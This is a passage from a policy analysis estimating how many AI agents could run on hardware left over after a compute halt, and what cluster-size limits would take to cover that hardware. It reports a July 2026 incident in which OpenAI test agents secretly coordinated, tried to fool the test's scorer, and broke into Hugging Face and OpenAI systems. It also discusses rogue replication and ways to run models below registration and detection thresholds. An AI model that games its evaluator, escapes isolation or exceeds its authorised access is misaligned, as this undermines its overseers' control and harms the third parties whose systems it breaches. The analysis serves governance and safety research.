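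Gaming computers are missing from the table because they are too slow. If 1% of owners took part, their cards could form at most about 300 swarms of 93 cards each. A swarm could run 100 conversations at once, but at only 0.6 tokens a second each. Even 300 swarms is an overestimate, because many of those cards have 16 GB of memory, which is too little for a single layer of K3.

### Which assumption matters most

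The next table starts from the middle estimate for case B and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Agents in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Share whose owners run the model | 1% to 50% | 2,700 to 133,000 |
| Agents per replica | 4 to 64 | 6,700 to 107,000 |
| H100-equivalents left | 0.3 to 2 million | 8,000 to 53,000 |
| H100-equivalents per replica | 32 to 8 | 20,000 to 80,000 |
| Share that can hold a replica | 20% to 60% | 13,000 to 40,000 |

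The assumption about what owners would do changes the result fifty-fold, more than any other assumption. Knowing their choices would therefore improve the estimate more than better chip counts would. In case A, cloud companies would be free to host K3, and customers who had lost ChatGPT or Claude would pay for it, so 10% may be too low. In case B, the share would depend on whether the order also banned small owners from running the model, and on how likely those owners thought they were to be caught.

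How far the order reaches matters even more. The number of agents falls from 208,000 in the middle row for case A to 1,300 in the middle row for case C, a factor of about 160. A government can decide how far an order reaches, but it can only influence what owners do.

Most of these agents would do ordinary work such as programming. A hostile operator would need only enough hardware for its own agents, and could rent it from owners who didn't know what it was for. A group of 1,200 agents would take up 0.6% of the middle capacity in case A, 4.5% in case B and 90% in case C.

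### What a leading lab runs

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five largest AI developers used at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab about 1 million and xAI (now SpaceXAI) 635,000. The OpenAI figure is fairly solid, because Epoch AI derived it from the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed, and a separate calculation from reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta involve more guesswork, because their parent companies also use AI chips for advertising and other products.

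With the table's middle assumptions, OpenAI could have run about 72,000 replicas of a K3-sized model, or 1.2 million agents, if it had used all its chips. The middle estimate for case B is about 2% of that. OpenAI's real number would probably be higher, because large groups of well-connected GPUs serve a model more efficiently.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, somewhat more than the 312,000 running the model in the middle of case A. The 40,000 in case B is less than half of the roughly 100,000 that OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

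A lab can also put most of its chips to work on one project, while the chips in the table belong to many owners. In case A, however, a single company could still host an operation on the scale of a leading lab. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave alone was running about two-thirds as much compute as Anthropic used.

These ratios will change. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to more than triple in 2026, while the world's stock of compute is growing about 2.6-fold a year. If the stock outside the hyperscalers grows at the world rate, it will fall further behind OpenAI's, but the number of agents it can run will still more than double each year.

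### How many copies do the threat models require?

One copy is enough to give weapons advice, while AI research that rivals a leading lab probably takes thousands. Rogue replication, in which AI agents copy themselves across the internet outside human control and coordinate their actions, is harder to place on this scale. It was a forecast when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of it in November 2024, but parts of it now look realistic. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes METR's later finding that models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic could start small rogue deployments inside those companies. Starting a few hidden copies is still much easier than keeping thousands running on other people's hardware.

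*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, considers a much more extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. The AI may be embedded in important systems and able to survive without people to maintain it. Vermeer sets no minimum number of copies, because the danger comes from where the AI is and what it can control.

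Replicas are harder to stop when they are spread across more places. One response Vermeer proposes is to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Vermeer doubts that this would work, and it could start a nuclear war. With ordinary enforcement, too, a hundred replicas are far easier to stop in one building than in a hundred offices, because officials can cut the power to one building but would have to find each office first.

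Another option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thinks would at best contain a rogue AI. It would stop a swarm, but a replica on a single server would keep running, cut off from most of its targets.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants acted as US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely. But the scenario assumed that spread from the start, so the exercise provides little evidence about how likely it is or how many copies it would take.

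### The attack on Hugging Face

About 700 AI agents took part in the July 2026 attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and the attackers came from this group. They hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

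The damage was serious but limited. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the worker processes or machines that handle Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems and exploited one other outside service. By July 13, when METR's study period ended, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

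At 16 agents per replica, 700 agents would need 44 replicas of a K3-sized model, or about 1,050 H100s. At 4 agents per replica, they would need 175 replicas and 4,200 H100s. Some agents could use far more reasoning tokens than OpenAI's public products allow, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), so the higher figure may be closer. Even 4,200 is about a tenth of the H100-equivalents running the model in the middle of case B.

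One weakness of this comparison is that an unreleased OpenAI model of unknown size, not K3, carried out most of the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. A less capable open-weight model might need more agents to do the same, or might fail however many agents it used.

It is also unclear whether the attack needed 700 agents. METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. For example, some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. But individual agents made the main discoveries. One found working login credentials and later the first way to extract data, and another was the first to run code on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds joined only after the first of these methods worked, and METR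 says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped.

A simple model shows how the number of agents could matter. If each agent has an independent chance q of finding a way in, the chance that at least one of n agents succeeds is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1%, the chance that at least one agent succeeds is 10% with ten agents, 63% with 100 and nearly 100% with 700, so cutting the group from 700 to 100 would help the defender only modestly. If q is 0.1%, the same cut reduces the chance of success from 50% to 10%. Large numbers of agents therefore matter most against well-defended targets. The formula probably overstates the value of extra agents, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things.

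The break-in began on July 11, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its agents until July 20, even though the agents were running on OpenAI's own systems. Officials looking for copies on other people's hardware would have much less information.

### Harmful work that can wait

Slow hardware is less of an obstacle to work with no deadline. In a ten-hour night, one conversation could produce:

- about 12 million tokens on eight GB300s with speculative decoding
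- about 540,000 tokens on a home cluster of sixteen desktop machines
- about 22,000 tokens on a swarm of 93 gaming cards.

The home cluster's output is enough for about a thousand agent steps, at the 444 tokens a coding agent typically writes per request. An operator could give the agent a program in the evening and read its list of suspected flaws in the morning. An operator planning an attack can also wait days for a good plan. The gaming cards could produce roughly one long chain of reasoning a night, which is too little for an agent that has to test its ideas and correct its mistakes.

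Searching code for flaws also splits easily into independent parts. Many slow conversations can each examine a different file, so total output matters more than the speed of any one conversation. 300 swarms running 100 conversations each could produce about 1.6 billion tokens a day. Gaming cards would add capacity for this kind of work, even though they count as zero agents in the table.

Speed matters more in a live intrusion, because the defender can respond. In July, the agents took about 30 hours to get from the first working credentials to running code on Hugging Face's servers. Agents working at a tenth of that speed would have needed over 12 days, and Hugging Face cut off their access after three days. A slower attack might have attracted less attention, though, and running the agents more slowly wouldn't lengthen the time they spend waiting for other computers.

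Mass persuasion requires many copies of a model, but probably not of the largest models. Writing 2,000 tokens a day to each of a million people takes about 23,000 tokens a second. A gaming card from 2020 can run a recent small model at 127 tokens a second, so about 180 such cards could do it, if a small model is persuasive enough. Getting people to read the messages would be harder than writing them. Limits on large clusters would do little to prevent this.

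AI research needs many fast copies and a great deal of computing for experiments. OpenAI's research and development used about 900,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. The 40,000 in the middle of case B is less than 5% of that, and using all of it to run agents would leave none for experiments. A group with so little hardware could still research small models and better software, but it would find it very hard to match a lab's pace before the halt. In case A, a large neocloud could supply enough hardware.

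### Would losing most of the compute remove most of the danger?

The best argument that it would is that attackers have to compete with defenders. A group of agents that finds flaws in software is much less dangerous if a hundred times as many agents are finding and fixing the same flaws. Vermeer makes a similar point about AI tools built to hunt a rogue AI. They could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to find hardware on many different devices. The defenders should win if ability depends on compute.

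A smaller stock of hardware would also make it harder for rogue agents to grow. To expand from a hundred replicas to ten thousand, they would have to obtain about 240,000 H100s, and sellers, power companies and cloud providers would have many chances to notice. And a halt that reached every large site would greatly slow AI research, which could otherwise produce much more dangerous models.

This argument has a gap, because the defenders may also lose their compute in a halt. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the July transcripts and used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services in six days. If the order stopped those services, a similar investigation would take far longer. The defenders would keep their advantage only if the order let them continue using advanced models, and that would leave some large sites running.

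The opposing argument is that a few hundred capable copies are enough to be dangerous, because many kinds of harm don't grow in proportion to computing. An attacker who finds a flaw in widely used software can exploit it on thousands of machines without running the model again. Instructions for making a weapon can be copied for free. At the middle rate of 16 agents per replica, 200 replicas could support 3,200 agents, more than four times as many as attacked Hugging Face. Renting the 4,800 H100s needed to run those replicas for a week would cost about $1.6 million at Hyperstack's price of $2 per GPU-hour, which a criminal group or a small state could afford.

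July's attack supports this argument as it applies to break-ins, but it isn't evidence that a few hundred copies could cause a global catastrophe. The agents had a capable model and little effective monitoring, and they broke into parts of Hugging Face, parts of OpenAI's research systems and at least one other service. Keeping control of many important systems for months, while people tried to remove the agents, would be much harder.

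How much the number of copies matters therefore depends on the type of harm. For break-ins and weapons advice, a few hundred copies of a good enough model would probably suffice, and all but the lowest estimates for cases B and C allow that many. For AI research, or a long contest with well-equipped defenders, losing most of the compute would remove much of the danger, but only if the halt reaches the large neoclouds. In case A, the hyperscalers' 71% of the world's AI compute would be gone, but the remaining hardware could still run hundreds of thousands of agents.

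### Evidence that would narrow the disagreement

The most useful experiment would repeat a simulated break-in with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents while keeping the total number of tokens the same. If the success rate leveled off at a few dozen agents, cutting the number of copies would offer little protection against such attacks. If it kept rising, each reduction would help. Researchers should also vary the agents' speed and use the best open-weight model, since most people could run that during a halt.

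OpenAI could help by publishing how many tokens the July agents used. It withheld some figures on how long their transcripts were, so outsiders can count the agents but can't tell how much computing the attack took. A short attack by 700 agents with huge reasoning budgets might have used as much computing as a far longer one by several thousand ordinary agents.

A lab could give the same AI research agents 5%, 20% and 100% of their usual computing for experiments and compare their progress over a few months. If the agents made nearly as much progress with 5% as with 100%, even the middle of case B would allow dangerous research.

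Records from cloud companies and GPU marketplaces could replace the guess that 10% of owners would run the model. They show how many suitable servers already host the largest open-weight models, and how quickly owners switch when prices rise. They can't show how owners would react to a legal ban, but past crackdowns on cryptocurrency mining might give some indication, because governments also ordered many small owners to turn off profitable machines then.

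## What cluster size would a halt have to cover?

The most detailed proposal is the international agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. It would require owners to register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and let inspectors monitor it. That limit would make it extremely slow to train a new frontier model outside the monitored sites, but it would do much less to stop people running an existing one. A single AMD server with two-thirds of the permitted computing power has enough memory to run Kimi K3.

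### What the agreement would require

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters above the limit and gather them into declared sites. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the speed of one H100. Because chips can calculate in several number formats, they also express the unit as a score:

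score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the limit for a cluster is 253,440. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owners have networked them to work together.

The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which a training run would need approval. They would take two years to reach 10^24, above which the agreement bans training. Few individuals own that much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A lower limit would affect more hobbyists and be harder to enforce, but Scher and colleagues say it might have to be lowered to eight.

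Eight is also the figure in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They suggested that international monitoring could begin above eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. According to a footnote to *Article II* in an earlier draft of the agreement on the book's website, they meant eight as a clearly safe limit, and twice as many is probably still safe for some time.

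### Is 16 too strict for training?

One critic, in an online discussion of the agreement, calculated how long 16 H100s would need for a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about the largest at the time:

5 × 10^26 / (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 2,000 years

The critic argued that runs of this size had not caused a catastrophe, so the limit could safely be higher. If better algorithms cut the required computation tenfold, 64 H100s would still need about 50 years.

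The calculation is correct for 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is now common, the time falls from 2,000 years to about 1,000. Many frontier models also take less computing than the critic assumed. At 10^26 operations, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, 16 H100s would need about 200 years.

But the agreement's ban starts at 10^24 operations, not 5 × 10^26. With 64 H100s, a developer could reach 10^24 in six months instead of two years. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the low ceiling on the grounds that nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model requires. It also cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, the critic's tenfold allowance would last only about two years.

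The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the agreement's ban on much AI research would work. If it did, a higher limit would be safe for much longer. Otherwise, even a limit of 16 would soon be too high, because offsetting a threefold gain every year would mean lowering it below a single H100 in about two and a half years.

### What the agreement permits for existing models

The agreement would let people keep using models trained before it took effect, however much computing the training took. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using open-weight models they have already downloaded. The agreement would instead restrict further training of those models and ban it above 10^23 operations. A model with as many active parameters as K3 would reach that limit after about 160 billion tokens of additional training.

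Running K3 on a small cluster would therefore not break the agreement's rules on AI use. This is consistent with the agreement's purpose of preventing superintelligence, but a government that wanted to stop people from running K3 could not simply adopt the same limit. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, warns that AI able to automate AI research might need little hardware to run and would be easy to copy.

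Current law also leaves out inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing rules based on computing thresholds and finds that they all apply only to training.

### How much memory fits under the limit

Sixteen 80 GB H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, too little for K3's 1,561 GB of weights. But the agreement's original limit counted only operations per second, and many other chips have more memory relative to their speed. Scher and colleagues knew that memory matters but judged operations per second more important, which is reasonable for training.

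The table applies the limit to hardware that could run large models, using the makers' specifications. The speeds leave out sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and often doubles the advertised figure. Apple doesn't publish a comparable speed, so the entry for its computers is an estimate.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Enough memory for K3? | Over the original limit? |
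|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1,280 GB | 54 TB/s | No | No |
| 16 H200s | 16 | 2,256 GB | 77 TB/s | Yes | No |
| 8 AMD MI325Xs | 10.6 | 2,048 GB | 48 TB/s | Yes | No |
| 7 B300s | 15.9 | 2,016 GB | 56 TB/s | Yes | No |
| 8 B300s | 18.2 | 2,304 GB | 64 TB/s | Yes | Yes |
| 50 A100s (80 GB) | 15.8 | 4,000 GB | 102 TB/s | Yes | No |
| 107 H20s | 16 | 10,272 GB | 428 TB/s | Yes, for at least five copies | No |
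| 16 DGX Sparks | 2 | 2,048 GB | 4.4 TB/s | Yes | No |
| 4 Macs (512 GB) | under 1 | 2,048 GB | 3.3 TB/s | Yes | No |

The seven B300s are the least realistic case, because Nvidia's standard server has eight and is over the limit. Seven fit only narrowly, and only if they are the server version, which Nvidia rates at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia rates the version for full racks at about 2,500, so only six of those would fit.

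The number format matters even more. An H100 gets the same score at 8 bits as at 16, but a B300 is much faster at 4-bit arithmetic and would count as 3.4 to 3.8 H100-equivalents if scored in that format. Only four would then fit under the limit, and their combined 1,152 GB of memory could not hold K3. Scher and colleagues don't specify which format to use when the scores differ. US export rules, which use the same kind of score, take the highest one.

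That choice makes no difference for the H200, A100 or H20, which score no higher at 8 or 4 bits than at 16. Sixteen H200s are two standard servers. The desktop machines are even harder to cover with the limit, because a cluster of 16 DGX Sparks runs K3 at up to 21 tokens a second with an eighth of the permitted computing power.

### The 2026 memory limit

In April 2026, MIRI changed the definition to cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s or more accelerator memory than their combined 1,280 GB. It made the change because of training, not inference. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) found that a limit on operations alone would not reliably prevent people from training large models on small clusters joined over the internet.

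The change also helps with inference, because it covers every data-center cluster in the table except the 16 H100s. Whether it covers the desktop machines depends on how inspectors interpret its wording. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) introduces the change as a limit on high-bandwidth memory, the type used in data-center accelerators, but the new definition refers to "accelerator memory". The desktop machines, DGX Sparks and Macs, use a cheaper type of memory that the graphics unit shares with the main processor.

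Some dangerous setups would stay below both limits. The 2.5-bit version of K3 fits on one server of eight H200s, which has 1,128 GB of GPU memory and counts as eight H100-equivalents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which beat K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test, runs on a computer with one gaming GPU and a large amount of ordinary memory. Halving both limits would cover the H200 server but not the gaming computer.

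Rahman expects the memory limit to burden few ordinary users, because workstations with four to eight GPUs and standard H100 servers stay below it. Universities may be an exception, since many of them still use A100s. Three old servers, each with eight 80 GB A100s, have a total of 1,920 GB of memory, so a university would have to register them even though together they have less computing power than eight H100s.

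### Other ways to set the limit

Other proposals allow much larger clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, three of which limit a cluster's speed. One is MIRI's. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a license above 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100-equivalents at 16 bits. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require one above 10^18, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Five B300 servers, each with its own copy of K3, would fit under the 10^17 limit. A US rule proposed under the Biden administration would have required reports only above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

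A government could also choose a different measure. The next table compares several measures by the K3 hardware they would cover and the owners they would affect.

| Limit | K3 hardware it covers | K3 hardware it misses | Ordinary owners affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | Servers with eight B300s | H200, A100 and MI325X clusters; desktop machines | Rooms with about 50 high-end gaming cards |
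| 1 H100-equivalent | Nearly everything except Macs | Macs | Anyone with four high-end gaming cards |
| 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory | All data-center clusters that hold K3 as published | Desktop machines, offloading, compressed copies | Universities with several old servers |
| 1,280 GB of any memory | Desktop machines and most offloading as well | Compressed copies | An office with more than 80 ordinary PCs |
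| Memory bandwidth of 16 H100s | H200, A100 and B300 clusters | MI325X servers, desktop machines | Rooms with about 54 high-end gaming cards |
| 25 gigabits a second between servers | Clusters with fast networks | Single servers, pipelines over slow links | Many server rooms |

The gaming-card figures treat 100 high-end cards as equivalent to 33 H100s, following *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). These figures matter only if the rules count gaming cards as AI chips. MIRI's definition could include such cards, because it covers hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. A gaming venue with 50 powerful computers might then have to register, even though its cards have too little memory for K3.

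Lowering the limit on operations is therefore a poor way to stop people from running large models. To cover the 16 DGX Sparks, the limit would have to be below two H100-equivalents, or about six gaming cards. To cover the four Macs, it would have to be low enough to affect people with one or two cards.

Memory bandwidth is a better measure of how many tokens a cluster could produce, but it doesn't separate home clusters from gaming computers either. With enough memory, hardware that reads 0.7 terabytes a second could run K3 as published at 5 tokens a second. One high-end gaming card reads about 1 terabyte a second.

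A limit on links would restrict inference the least. A B300 server needs no fast outside connection, and a pipeline across two servers sends at most 129 kilobytes per token. At 100 tokens a second, that is about 0.1 gigabits a second, far below the agreement's 25 gigabits a second. Link limits could be more useful inside monitored sites, where the agreement would let inspectors restrict links and memory bandwidth so that chips could run existing models but not train new ones.

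Total memory is the best measure of whether a model fits. But a limit that excludes ordinary memory would let people offload most of a model to it, and a limit that counts all of it would affect offices and database servers that have nothing to do with AI. A workable compromise might count ordinary memory only in machines that also have a strong accelerator, or that share their memory with one. That would cover the DGX Sparks, the large Macs and the computers that hobbyists build for offloading. It would miss smaller machines such as the 64 GB laptop that runs K3 from disk, but that matters less because the laptop produces only one token every three seconds.

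### Joining clusters below the limit

Several clusters below the limit could run K3 together over the internet. Three H100 servers in different cities, each with half the permitted memory and computing power, could produce an estimated 8 tokens a second. A closed model with 10 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes and need five sites with 1,280 GB each. If each hop between sites took 30 milliseconds, the model could produce at most about 7 tokens a second without speculative decoding.

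The agreement already requires registration for this, because it counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are. The same rule would cover a swarm of 93 gaming cards, which add up to about 31 H100-equivalents. The rule would be hard to enforce. MIRI acknowledges that an operator caught with one small cluster could deny that it was part of a larger one.

Joining clusters is mainly useful when a model is too big for one site. If each site can hold a complete copy, the sites don't have to share the work of producing each token, and agents on different copies can coordinate through text messages. A hundred sites with 16 H200s each could run at least 100 copies of K3, or about 1,600 agents at the middle rate of 16 per copy. A limit on the size of each cluster therefore doesn't limit the total number of agents. Officials would need to track the chips themselves to limit that total,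 including chips in clusters too small to register.

### The smallest cluster inspectors could find

MIRI concedes that officials probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find AI data centers only above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Data centers of that size use around 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment. A cluster of 1,000 has cooling units that look like those on hospitals and hotels, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

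Electricity records have similar limits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. A 0.1-megawatt data center also resembles millions of ordinary business customers. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Owners who hide a site would make the search harder.

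For smaller clusters, officials would have to rely on sales records, mandatory registration, informants and inspections. If the narrow count is a million H100-equivalents, all in clusters of 16, there would be 62,500 clusters. Many are probably larger, so there would be fewer, but inspectors would still have to check tens of thousands of sites or trust what the owners reported.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the agreement could instead work in stages, starting with the largest sites. Countries might have 10 days to declare data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. Officials could realistically do this in an emergency, but a site just under 10,000 H100-equivalents could hold about 400 copies of K3. At 16 agents per copy, the site could run more than 6,000 agents, about nine times as many as attacked Hugging Face.
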